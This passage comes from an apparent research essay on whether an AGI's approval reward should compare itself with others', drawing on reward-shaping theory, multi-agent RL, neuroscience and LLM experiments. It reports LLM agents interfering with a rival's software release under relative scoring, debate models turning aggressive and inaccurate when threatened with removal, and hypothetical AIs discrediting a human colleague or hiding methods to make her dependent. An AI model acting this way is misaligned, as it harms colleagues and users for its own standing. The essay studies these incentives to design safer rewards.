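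*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the reward, other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based reward, may alter which behaviour is best, unless one knows more about the environment. A later paper, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), extends both results to several agents. Adding potential-based rewards preserves every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own), but adding other rewards may not.

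Subtracting a colleague's approval every day is not potential-based, because the AI keeps benefiting for as long as the colleague's approval stays low. Programmers could make the comparison potential-based by setting the potential higher when the colleague is further behind. The AI would then gain reward when the colleague slips and lose that gain when the colleague recovers or the episode ends. *MARS-RA* (2026) describes a related method for teams of cooperating agents. It converts comparisons between agents into scores for their contributions, then uses the scores as potentials to avoid biasing what the agents learn to achieve.

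This guarantee covers the behaviour that would be best for the agent, which a brain-like AGI might not learn. It would learn to want whatever tended to precede reward. If it received a little reward each time its colleague stumbled, it might come to like seeing the colleague stumble, even though later losses would cancel that reward.

### Scoring an agent against its own absence

Another kind of comparison can make agents more cooperative. A difference reward measures how much an agent adds to the result of its team:

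*D* = *G* − *G*₀

*G* is the team's result, and *G*₀ is what the result would have been if the agent had been absent or had taken some fixed action. Wolpert and Tumer studied rewards of this kind, including one called "wonderful life utility", in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, a 2001 NASA paper. In a summary of the method, the computer scientist José Vidal suggests using the agent's average action as the fixed one.

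In the example, suppose the team's result is the sum of the AI's and the human's approval, and the human would have 8 units without the AI. Improving its own work then gives the AI a reward of 16 − 8 = 8, discrediting the human gives it 9 − 8 = 1, and teaching the human gives it 17 − 8 = 9, so the AI teaches. The AI cannot change the 8 units the human would have had without it, so subtracting them does not change how its actions rank. If the human had the same kind of reward, neither could gain by making the other fail unless this also made the team do better.

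Rewarding every agent for the team's result would rank actions the same way, but in a large team an agent can hardly tell its own effect from everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer found in experiments that their rewards worked better than a shared team reward. A recent survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that adding potentials to difference rewards can speed up learning without changing the equilibria.

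The weak point is that somebody has to estimate *G*₀. If the programmers ask only what would happen if the AI disappeared today, the AI could gain by making the human dependent on it. If it kept its methods secret until the human could earn only 3 units alone, its measured contribution would rise by 5 without any benefit to the team. Asking what would have happened if the AI had never joined avoids this problem, but the answer is harder to estimate.

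### Agents with envy and guilt

Several researchers have trained agents with comparative rewards in simple video games. These agents compare apples or work done, not approval, and they are far simpler than a brain-like AGI, but the experiments can show how a learning algorithm responds to a comparative reward.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula from economics. For two agents it is

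*r* = own apples − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

The α term crudely models envy, and the β term crudely models guilt. The researchers trained groups of five agents in two games. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one place. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50.

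Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two out of five guilty agents regularly did the cleaning. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent in a group of five stopped the others from overpicking by fining them. The group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines.

A smaller game showed envy more directly. One agent had twice as many apples in its room as the other. The poorer agent could press a button to remove the richer one's uneaten apples, but gained no apples by doing so. Selfish agents left the button alone, but envious ones pressed it.

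This kind of envy is weaker than a constant comparison weight in one respect, because it stops at equality. The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If we apply these values to approval in the earlier example, A scores 8, B scores 4.95, C scores −8 and doing nothing scores −4. The AI therefore improves its own work, since equal approval is enough to end the envy. If it cannot improve, it discredits the human.

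The effect of a comparison also depends on what the agents compare. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the cleaning game and penalises agents mainly for cleaning less than the group's average, which it interprets as a desire for a better reputation than one's peers. Both the agents and 120 human participants, playing in groups of five, cleaned more and earned more as a group when they could track who had cleaned than when they were anonymous. In this game, the easiest way to keep up with the others is to clean, which also helps them. An agent could in principle lower the average by stopping others from cleaning, but then fewer apples would grow.

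*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) tested goodwill by giving each agent a social value orientation, an angle that sets a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others. At 0° the target is selfish, at 45° it is equal shares, and at 90° all the reward should go to the others. An agent loses reward when the actual division misses its target. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five, and measured each group's total reward.

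| Population | Harvest game | Cleaning game |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 |
| All wanting equal shares (45°) | 666 | 1 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The altruistic populations did much better than the selfish ones, but a few of their members got most of the reward. In the cleaning game, mixed populations did best. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later found that mixed orientations produce varied behaviour in other kinds of dilemma too (*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*).

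The target is a ratio, so it differs from a comparison weight. Much like an envious agent, an agent at 45° loses reward when others get more than it does. McKee and colleagues did not test angles below 0°, where an agent would want others to lose, so their results provide little evidence about rivals.

Including partners' payoffs in an agent's reward does not always help. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares agents rewarded this way with agents rewarded only for their own payoffs. In a negotiation game, one learning algorithm lost heavily in three of seven runs when rewarded only for its own payoff, but made large gains when its reward included its partners' payoffs. For some other combinations of algorithm and game, adding partners' payoffs made the learned behaviour worse.

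An agent at the opposite extreme cares only about another's loss. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) analyses agents that learn to minimise a partner's reward. Programmers sometimes use these agents to test how robust the partner is. In a cooperative game, such an agent may choose a move that guarantees the partner a bad result, even against its own interest in the game, which the paper calls self-sabotage. This behaviour corresponds to a comparison weight so large that the agent's own approval no longer matters.

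### Language models in competition

Most of the recent experiments use large language models (LLMs). Researchers usually tell the model about a score in its instructions rather than training it on that score. The results therefore show how a trained model responds to a competitive goal, which is weaker evidence about what a comparative reward would teach a brain-like AGI.

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose how to allocate points between themselves and a peer. In one version, the options ranged from the model gaining 5 points and the peer 7, down to the model losing 1 point and the peer 6. Choosing the last option makes sense only if λ is above 0.75. Some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others took as many points as they could.

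*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests the incentive more directly. Two copies of the same model each had a software release to finish, and each could interfere with the other's. Kanchi told them that their score depended either on their own result or on the difference between the two results (the λ = 1 case). The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which a model interfered when the instructions listed interference as a possible action.

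| Model | Own result, effect not stated | Difference, effect not stated | Own result, effect stated | Difference, effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

The relative score made interference more common, especially when the instructions also stated what interference would achieve. Without that statement, the increase was statistically clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model interfered when the instructions left interference off the list of actions, even though the tool for it was still available, so the incentive was not enough by itself. The agent that started behind never finished its own release, so it was in much the same position as the AI that has no room to improve.

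Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes across this environment and a second one, even though interfering would have raised their scores. Their stated reasons were mostly about harm and fairness. An agent can therefore have other motives that outweigh a competitive goal, at least when that goal comes from its instructions.

Competition can also damage the work. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had four leading models of the time debate a question, and in one condition told them that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, a score for boasting, aggression and similar behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The effects were much smaller on questions with a definite answer. Adding a fair judge who commented on the quality of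 the work lowered the behaviour score on the essays to 0.71. The instructions combined rivalry with a threat of removal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Bad behaviour does not always help an agent in a competition. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents competed for karma, a score for their posts, and could see one another's standings. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. But the harm was in the content, so the result is weaker evidence about sabotage between rivals.

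In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small LLMs wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience chose between competing versions. Training the models on the winning versions made them more persuasive, but in nine out of ten cases it also increased harmful content. For one model, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

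The baseline result suggests that this may not be evidence against rank rewards specifically. During training, both versions came from the same model and neither could affect how good the other was, so the model could win only by pleasing the audience more, not by sabotaging a rival. An absolute reward for the audience's approval might well have taught it the same exaggerations.

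## Whether people and monkeys score social reward against others

Byrnes's circuit for Approval Reward has a comparison weight of zero. If the human brain works as he thinks, someone else's success should not directly make your own less rewarding. Neuroscientists can test this by keeping one subject's reward fixed and changing what another gets. They have mostly done so with money for people and water for monkeys, and the other's reward usually does make a difference. There is much less evidence on praise.

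### The same pay, with a richer partner

*Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), by Klaus Fliessbach and colleagues, describes a well-known experiment in which pairs of men lay in adjacent brain scanners and earned money for correct answers in a simple estimation task. The researchers measured activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people receive money and other rewards. According to HealthDay's *Social Comparison Important in Brain's Reward Processing*, 19 pairs took part, and the region responded more strongly when a man earned more relative to his partner, whatever the absolute amount.

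Fliessbach, Phillipps and colleagues (2012), in *Neural responses to advantageous and disadvantageous inequity*, added 32 women to 32 men from the earlier experiment, so their study is only partly a replication. In each of 300 rounds, both participants briefly saw some dots, then saw a number and decided whether there had been more or fewer dots than that number. A screen then showed who was right and what each had earned. When both were right, a computer chose their pay at random. In three of the possible outcomes, the participant earned about €60 and only the partner's pay differed.

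| Partner's pay | Activity in the participant's ventral striatum | Participant's average rating, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | Lower than with equal pay | 1.3 |
| €60 | (Equal pay) | 4.0 |
| €30 | Not clearly different from equal pay | 3.5 |

Resentment of an unfair partner is not a good explanation, because the partner hadn't chosen the split and the participant couldn't change it. A less social explanation is harder to exclude. Participants earned €120 in some rounds, so seeing that amount on the screen may have reminded them of what they could have won. Fliessbach and colleagues acknowledge that the striatum's response to a reward also depends on the alternatives. To rule this explanation out, they would have needed rounds in which nobody received the €120.

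A fixed comparison weight would not produce the pattern in the table. At λ = ½, the three outcomes would be worth 0, 30 and 45, so being ahead would be clearly better than being equal. The pattern is closer to the envy formula that Hughes and colleagues gave their apple-picking agents, in which another's reward hurts only when it is larger than the agent's own. Ratings fell by half a point when the participant was ahead, which suggests a little guilt. But participants gave these ratings three to six months after the scan, and Fliessbach and colleagues suspect that some said they disliked being overpaid because they felt they should.

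Other experiments did find that doing better than others is rewarding. Bault, Joffily and colleagues (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison*, found more activity in the striatum when people won more from a lottery than someone else. In *The envious brain* (2010), when players who had lost money learned that another player had lost even more, activity in their ventral striatum could rise to about the level of a real gain. A meta-analysis, *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, found that the right striatum responds when people do better than others in money or status.

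The effect can also reverse. Fliessbach and colleagues discuss a 2010 experiment in which Tricomi and others made one participant richer than the other before the scan. The richer participants then had less activity in the ventral striatum for outcomes that favoured them. If the brain has a comparison weight, it varies between situations.

### Praise in the scanner

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people and found that gaining a good reputation activates areas of the striatum that overlap with those activated by monetary rewards. This overlap doesn't show that people compare their praise with others' as they compare their pay, because a region can respond to both rewards without processing them identically.

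Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, used a similar method. They interviewed 31 people on camera and told them that ten reviewers, who did not actually exist, would watch the video and pick words to describe them. In the scanner, participants saw more and less flattering words about themselves and, in separate trials, about a stranger. The researchers measured how much more the brain responded to the more flattering words about the participant than to the less flattering ones, then subtracted the same difference for words about the stranger.

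This resembles a comparison weight, but the researchers did the subtracting, to remove any response people have to nice words in general. Suppose a participant's striatum responds with 6 to a very flattering word about herself, 2 to a mildly flattering one, and 1 to any word about the stranger. The result is (6 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 4. If she resented praise for the stranger, and very flattering words about him produced −1 instead, the result would be (6 − 2) − (−1 − 1) = 6. Both results are positive, so a positive result doesn't show whether praise for the stranger made her own praise less rewarding.

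When Meshi and colleagues left the stranger out of the calculation, more flattering words about the participant still produced more activity in the striatum. An absolute reward would have this effect, although some of it may be a general response to nice words. Heavy Facebook users had a larger response in one part of the striatum, but only when the stranger's praise was subtracted. They may care more about relative praise, or the subtraction may just have removed noise.

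In Korn, Fan and colleagues (2014), *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits*, participants played Monopoly in groups of five for 75 minutes and then rated one another's characters. They later saw what they believed was the average rating from three of the other players. In the German participants, ventral striatum activity was higher when the feedback was more positive. Responses to the feedback did not differ measurably between participants who had done well in the game and those who had done badly. But this is little evidence about whether people compare their social reward with others', because nobody learned how their ratings ranked within the group.

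Some experiments include rivals but don't separate approval from winning. In *Social pain and social gain in the adolescent brain*, Dalgleish, Walsh and colleagues (2017) told 56 people aged 17 to 20 that six judges were rating them and three rivals, and that the ratings would decide who had to leave the game. Positive feedback activated the ventral striatum, but it also meant a better chance of staying in. In *Blend in or stand out*, two advisers competed for a client. The ventral striatum responded both when a participant's advice proved more accurate than the rival's and when the client chose the participant. Its activity also tracked how similar the two advisers' advice was, before anyone knew whose was better, so agreeing with a rival may be rewarding too.

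None of these experiments gave participants the same praise each time while varying how warmly a rival was praised. Fliessbach's experiment did the equivalent with money.

In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would rather have more of something than others, or a larger amount of it but less than others. Praise from a supervisor was among the things people cared most about being ahead in. This is some evidence against a purely absolute desire for praise, but not necessarily against a purely absolute reward, because an employee may have learned that a supervisor who praises a colleague more will also promote that colleague first.

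*Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2021) describes an archival study of German fighter pilots in the Second World War. After an armed forces bulletin reported the exploits of a pilot who had shot down ten British planes in a day, the best of his former peers shot down many more planes and survived just as often. The others shot down few more and died at a higher rate. Recognition of a former peer evidently changed their behavior, but we can't tell from the deaths whether the pilots were envious, inspired or competing for a limited supply of glory.

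### A neighbour's water

The evidence from monkeys is stronger because researchers can record from single neurons and control more of the situation. Noritake, Ninomiya and Isoda (2018), in *Social reward monitoring and valuation in the macaque brain*, sat two macaques opposite each other and showed them pictures that signaled each one's chance of getting water. In some trials a monkey's own chance stayed at 20% while its partner's was 25%, 50% or 75%. The monkey licked less in anticipation of its own water when its partner's chance was higher. The effect was absent when a bottle replaced the partner.

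*Social Subjective Value in the Primate Midbrain*, a commentary by Dal Monte, Fan and Chang (2018), reports that some neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the monkey's own chance of water, while others tracked the partner's. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain combined the two, firing more as the monkey's own chance rose and less as its partner's rose. This looks a lot like *a* − λ*b* with a positive λ. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review, concludes that getting less than another monkey seems to have negative value for these neurons.

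In *Socially relative reward valuation in the primate brain*, Isoda goes further and says that reward valuation in social contexts is relative by nature. The water experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the two monkeys never drank in the same trial. The partner's turn came first, and if it drank, the other monkey was certain to get nothing. If the partner had a 75% chance of water and missed out, the monkey's own chance rose from 20% to 80% (0.2 ÷ 0.25). The monkeys could therefore have learned that a partner's drink meant they would get no water.

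The bottle is a good control because the same rule applied to it and the monkeys didn't seem to care, so the rule alone was not enough to produce the effect. But the monkeys may have competed with other monkeys for food before the experiment, and presumably never with a bottle. They also met the bottle first and the partner later, after more practice.

*social neurophysiology*, a page from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, describes another experiment, without that rule. Monkeys took turns touching a screen, which delivered a reward first to the monkey that touched it and then to the other. Some neurons in the striatum still reflected the inequality between the rewards, which makes it less likely that the comparison is only a side effect of one monkey's drink ruling out the other's.

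Later work identified part of the neural pathway for this comparison. Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues (2023), in *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*, used viruses to make the neurons that run from the medial prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus sensitive to a drug that silences them. The table shows how licking correlated with each monkey's chance of water, on a scale from −1 to 1.

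| Monkey | Own chance, route working | Own chance, route blocked | Partner's chance, route working | Partner's chance, route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The correlations are small, but each comes from more than a thousand trials. Blocking the route left the effect of the monkey's own chance of reward intact but weakened the effect of its partner's, which disappeared entirely in monkey P. So a brain can lose much of its comparison with others and still value its own reward normally, which suggests that *a* and λ*b* depend on partly separate mechanisms. With only two monkeys, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how macaques in general behave.

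It is less clear what the route carries. Another team stimulated the same connection in mice, which then won more contests with their cage mates, and that team thinks the connection carries information about social rank. Noritake and colleagues suggest the stimulation may instead have made the mice expect more reward for their rivals and so compete harder.

Individuals also differ in how much they compare rewards. *Cognitive genomics of learning delay and low level of social performance monitoring* (Ninomiya, Noritake and colleagues, 2022) describes a third monkey in the water experiment whose licking depended less on its partner's chances. Another monkey, probably its cousin, made poor use of information about a partner's choices, and the two shared unusual genetic variants. The tendency to compare may be inherited, but the third monkey's genes may instead have affected learning or attention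 in general, because it was also less sensitive to its own chances and needed 18 days to learn a distinction that the others learned in two or three.

The prefrontal neurons are a reason to doubt that all social reward is relative, because they track each animal's reward separately. Noritake and Isoda, in *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others’ reward prediction*, found that this region registers surprises about both animals' rewards at the same time. A brain that represents both amounts could subtract the other animal's reward from its own, as it did in the water experiment, but it could also ignore that reward or add it.

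### Acceptance, respect and rank

Psychologists have a related disagreement about self-esteem. According to sociometer theory, which Mark Leary and others developed, self-esteem measures how much other people accept you, while according to hierometer theory it tracks your place in a hierarchy. A group can accept all its members, so a brain that tracked only acceptance would not need to compare itself with others.

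Mahadevan and colleagues tested hierometer theory in five studies with 2,018 people. They distinguished socioeconomic status (education, income and occupation) from the respect and admiration people receive. Self-esteem followed respect and admiration more closely than socioeconomic status, and it rose when the researchers experimentally increased respect and admiration. They also cite earlier experiments in which acceptance and status independently affected self-esteem. On this evidence, self-esteem responds to both acceptance and status, so the two theories are compatible.

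This still doesn't show that self-esteem is relative, because within any one group, the person who receives the most respect also ranks highest. To test whether self-esteem tracks respect or rank, researchers could raise the respect that every member receives by the same amount and let everyone know it. Everyone's self-esteem should rise if it tracks respect, and nobody's should if it tracks rank.

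*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which the debate about Byrnes's theory calls prestige. Deference is comparative because it places the other person above you. A rich man gets no status for his money from a neighbour who is just as rich. Acceptance need not be comparative, since two people of very different status can be equally well accepted in the same group.

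After reviewing many studies, Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is fundamental. Well-being and health seem to depend on status, people react strongly to threats to it, and it matters across cultures, ages and personalities. The desire also doesn't seem to come merely from the need to belong. This is evidence against any theory that people want only to be liked. Byrnes's theory is broader, since Approval Reward covers admiration and credit as well as affection, but his circuit would still have to account for the desire to rank above others.

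But a desire can be "fundamental" without being innate. Anderson and colleagues point out that present social conditions would probably create a strong desire for status, whatever the role of evolution. Hierarchies seem to form wherever people live together, and those at the top get more attention, more influence and better access to scarce resources. A child with no innate interest in rank would have many chances to learn the benefits of high rank.

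### Telling an innate comparison from a learned one

The people in these scanners were adults or nearly so, and had spent many years among siblings, classmates or colleagues. They had presumably often received less when somebody else received more. The same scans could therefore come from brains that started with a reward function that subtracts other people's rewards, or from brains that learned to treat other people's gains as a bad sign.

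The signal's location in the brain is only a weak clue. Byrnes assigns the striatum to the learning part of the brain, so a comparison there is compatible with his theory. The monkey results fit less easily, because the lateral hypothalamus belongs to the part he thinks is hardwired by evolution. But information about the partner reaches it from the cortex, and the circuit Byrnes proposes also relies on learned guesses about other people's feelings. His theory doesn't predict that a friend's good fortune should directly make one's own reward worth less. He could reply that the partner was not a friend, or that watching it drink made the monkey thirsty and frustrated, as the juice box does in his account of envy.

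Evidence from small children and other species is somewhat better support for an innate comparison. Fliessbach and colleagues cite studies in which small children, capuchin monkeys and dogs reacted to unequal rewards. There are few reports of animals refusing an advantage, so a general concern for fairness would not explain these reactions well. An innate comparison is more plausible the more widespread the reaction is and the earlier it begins. But small children have already had to share toys and their parents' attention, and animals in groups compete for food. If nearly every social animal has occasion to learn to compare rewards, a learned reaction would look universal too.

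More decisive tests would control the experience itself. The table gives what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Test | If the comparison is innate | If the comparison is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Raise animals that never have to compete, then give a neighbour more | The animal values its own reward less once it notices the neighbour's | The neighbour's reward has no effect until the animal has experience of competing |
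| Train two animals so that one's reward always means a reward for the other | The neighbour's reward stays unwelcome in itself, even if it is also a good sign | The neighbour's reward becomes purely good news |
| Keep a person's praise fixed and vary a rival's, over many sessions in which nothing else is at stake | The rival's praise keeps its effect | The effect fades, though perhaps slowly |

Ninomiya and colleagues used a task in which two monkeys took turns choosing a button, and both received a reward if the choice was right. For the second test, researchers could train one group of monkeys on this task and another on the rivalrous one, then compare how each group responds to a partner's water. The effect's slow appearance would not be enough evidence, since the monkeys had to learn what the pictures meant in any case.

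Byrnes's frustration theory makes the reaction innate but not social, so it doesn't fit fully in either column. If he is right, seeing a full water bottle out of reach should affect a monkey much as seeing a partner drink does, at least if both make the monkey think of water equally vividly. The bottle in the 2018 experiment had no such effect, which counts against the theory, although a bottle collecting water may not remind a monkey of drinking as strongly as another monkey does.

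Even if the brain innately compares water rewards with those of others, it may not score approval the same way, since different circuits could be responsible. But innate comparison would weaken the case for borrowing only part of the human reward function, because the kind people Byrnes takes as his evidence would have grown up with comparison built in. If comparison is learned instead, an AGI might learn it even if programmers leave it out of the reward function.

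## How comparison can return through learning

Suppose programmers give a brain-like AGI a purely absolute approval reward, with no innate comparisons. The AI still has to learn what to expect, how much its options are worth and what to want, and the approval other people receive can affect all of this. That wouldn't automatically make the AI a rival. As the baseline result shows, subtracting an amount from the AI's reward gives it a motive to harm a colleague only if harming her can lower that amount.

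### Getting used to praise

An AI that expects 9 units of approval and receives 7 has a reward prediction error of 7 − 9 = −2. Reinforcement learning agents correct their expectations by adding a fraction of this error, called the learning rate, to what they expected. With a learning rate of ½, an AI that keeps receiving 7 expects 8 the next time, then 7.5, then 7.25, and the error shrinks towards zero. Likewise, if the approval it receives rises to 9 and stays there, the first 9 is a surprise, but the AI soon comes to expect it.

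*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) uses prediction error to explain why people get used to good things. Once the agent expects the reward, the error disappears, although the reward is as large as ever and the agent still values its situation highly. If the reward then stops, the error becomes negative, which the theory identifies with distress.

This process uses only the AI's own approval and past. It doesn't change what the AI should choose, since an AI fully used to 9 still does better with 9 than with 7.

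People may be different, because they seem to care about the surprises themselves. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites a gambling experiment in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. But *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) found that three formulas matched people's happiness ratings about equally well. The average correlation was 0.56 for the paper's own surprise-based formula, 0.60 for the formula from the gambling research, and 0.59 for adding up the rewards. An agent that wanted pleasant surprises would gain by expecting little, but it would have no reason to harm a colleague unless it based its expectations on her results.

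Approval seems to affect self-esteem in a similar way. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) scanned 40 people who believed 184 strangers had judged their online profiles. A colour showed how generous each stranger generally was with approval. Participants guessed whether the stranger liked them, saw a thumbs up or thumbs down, and regularly rated how good they felt about themselves. The feedback actually came from a computer, with approval rates of 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% for the four groups of strangers.

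If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, someone who knows these rates expects 0.7 from the most generous group and −0.7 from the harshest. A thumbs up from a generous stranger then gives a prediction error of 0.3, and one from a harsh stranger gives an error of 1.7. Self-esteem did rise most after approval from the harshest group, and it fell most after disapproval from the most generous. A sum of recent errors, with less weight on older ones, explained about a third of the variation in a typical participant's self-esteem ratings. Activity in the ventral striatum also followed the errors.

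This looks like an effect of expectation alone, but it could also come from comparison with other people. A stranger who likes only 15% of profiles has rejected most of the other participants, so their approval implies a high rank. Researchers could separate the two explanations by revealing, along with the thumbs up, that a supposedly harsh stranger had liked everyone. The approval would still be surprising, but it would no longer put the participant ahead of anyone.

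In a control task, participants watched strangers judge somebody else, and their self-esteem did not respond as it had when strangers judged them. This is slight evidence against comparison, since another person's approval didn't seem to lower their self-esteem. But nobody was judging the participants at the time, so they had no new approval of their own to compare with the other person's.

*Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (Low, Hopper and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed these data together with data from other participants, including 61 people with unusually high or low self-esteem. It found that momentary self-esteem tracks how fast people think others' approval of them is changing. The paper's model did much better than the older one for only about a tenth of the participants, and slightly better or no worse for most of the rest.

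Byrnes has another explanation for why praise wears off. A reader asked him why people don't form a group, admire one another and collect the reward forever. He replied that friends do enjoy one another's admiration, but that a reliable admirer stops being exciting. If Zoe will think you are great whatever you do, little is at stake in your next conversation with her. Your arousal falls, and because arousal scales the reward, her admiration becomes less rewarding. You take her for granted and try to impress someone else. He makes an exception for admirers who are exciting for another reason, such as someone you are madly in love with.

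An AI that has merely come to expect Zoe's praise has a smaller prediction error when she praises it, but it still receives the full reward. If its arousal towards her falls, the reward itself shrinks. The AI then has less reason to please her and more reason to look for a tougher audience, but it still has no reason to lower a rival.

### The same praise among better alternatives

People also judge a reward by the other rewards available at the time. One theory of how they do this is range adaptation, in which the brain stores a reward *R* as its position between the lowest and highest rewards in that context:

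*R′* = (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min)

Suppose an AI edits reports and designs posters. Its two ways of editing receive approval scores of 14 and 50, and its three ways of designing receive 14, 50 and 86. Rescaled to each task's range, 50 becomes (50 − 14)/(50 − 14) = 1 in editing and (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5 in design. If the AI remembers only these adapted values, it will later prefer the better way of editing to the second-best way of designing, although people approve of both equally.

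The numbers come from *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023), which reports eight experiments with 500 people. Participants learned which symbols gave the highest rewards within small fixed sets, then chose between symbols from different sets. They were less likely to choose a symbol worth 50 if it had been the middle of a wide range than if it had been the top of a narrow one. But they still preferred a symbol worth 86 to one worth 50 when each had been the best in its set, so they had kept some information about absolute amounts. They also valued middle-ranked symbols almost as little as the worst ones, which the simple formula doesn't predict.

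Range adaptation can help people learn because it magnifies small differences within a set of options, but it can mislead them when they choose between options from different sets. In an earlier study, *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred options that lost money to options that won it. Researchers now often assume a mixture. For example, the model in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* averages a value adapted to all the outcomes so far with a value adapted to the current choice.

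Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a rival explanation that involves no comparison of rewards. They argue that people tend to repeat what they have chosen before. Suppose two symbols each win 70% of the time, but one is paired with a symbol that wins 20% of the time and the other with a symbol that wins 50%. In the first pair, you quickly settle on the better symbol and keep choosing it. In the second, you switch more often. Later, you may prefer the 70% symbol you chose more, although the other is just as good. They tested this on 349 new participants and six older datasets, and a model that combined ordinary reward learning with repetition did better than all the versions of range adaptation they tried.

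But repetition is unlikely to be the only cause. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) asked people to estimate how much each option was worth before they chose between them, and context had already distorted these estimates.

Language models have shown a similar bias. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of past payouts from pairs of slot machines. One pair paid about $15 and $18, another about $21 and $24. The models then had to choose between machines from different pairs. The table shows how often two of the models correctly chose the $21 machine, the worse of its pair, over the $18 machine, the better of its pair.

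| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of payouts | 17% | 50% |
| List that also states the difference within each pair | 3% | 13% |
| Plain list, plus a request to estimate each machine's payout first | 97% | 80% |

Habit can't explain this bias, because the prompts contained no record of the models' earlier choices. A lack of information about absolute amounts can't explain it either, because the prompts included every payout and the models used this information when prompted for an estimate.

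*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) reports a larger study, with five tasks and four models. Stating the differences raised accuracy within the original sets from 75% to 82%, but lowered accuracy on new combinations from 77% to 73%. Another model showed the bias without any training for conversation, so human feedback isn't necessary to produce it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models, and even weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI, which would learn from rewards rather than from a list in a prompt.

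In all these experiments, the context consisted of the learner's own options. Range adaptation would introduce social comparison only if the AI treated the approval a colleague receives as part of the range. No experiment described here tests that, but the consequences are easy to work out. Suppose the AI receives 6 units of approval and its human colleague receives 9. If the AI discredited her, it would receive 5 and she would receive 4. The lowest approval in the range is 0.

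| Action | AI's approval | Human's approval | Value if the range is current | Value if the range stays at 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Discredit the human | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.56 |

If the AI adapts to the current range, it learns that discrediting the human is better, even though its own approval falls, because harming her lowers the top of the range. If it remembers that 9 is possible, the top doesn't move, and working normally remains the better choice. So range adaptation could turn an AI with an absolute reward into a rival, but only if the range includes other people's approval and the AI can change that range. An AI that also estimates how much approval each action will bring could avoid the mistake, much as the language models did.

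### A colleague who shows what is possible

The AI can also learn from a colleague's success what it might achieve itself. If it is used to receiving 6 and the human gets 9 for similar work, it may conclude that it could get 9 too. An agent with a purely absolute reward should treat this as good news and try to find out how the human did it.

The prediction error reflects this good news, because in its full form it includes changes in what the agent expects later. Leaving out the discount factor, it is

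δ = reward now + new expectation − old expectation

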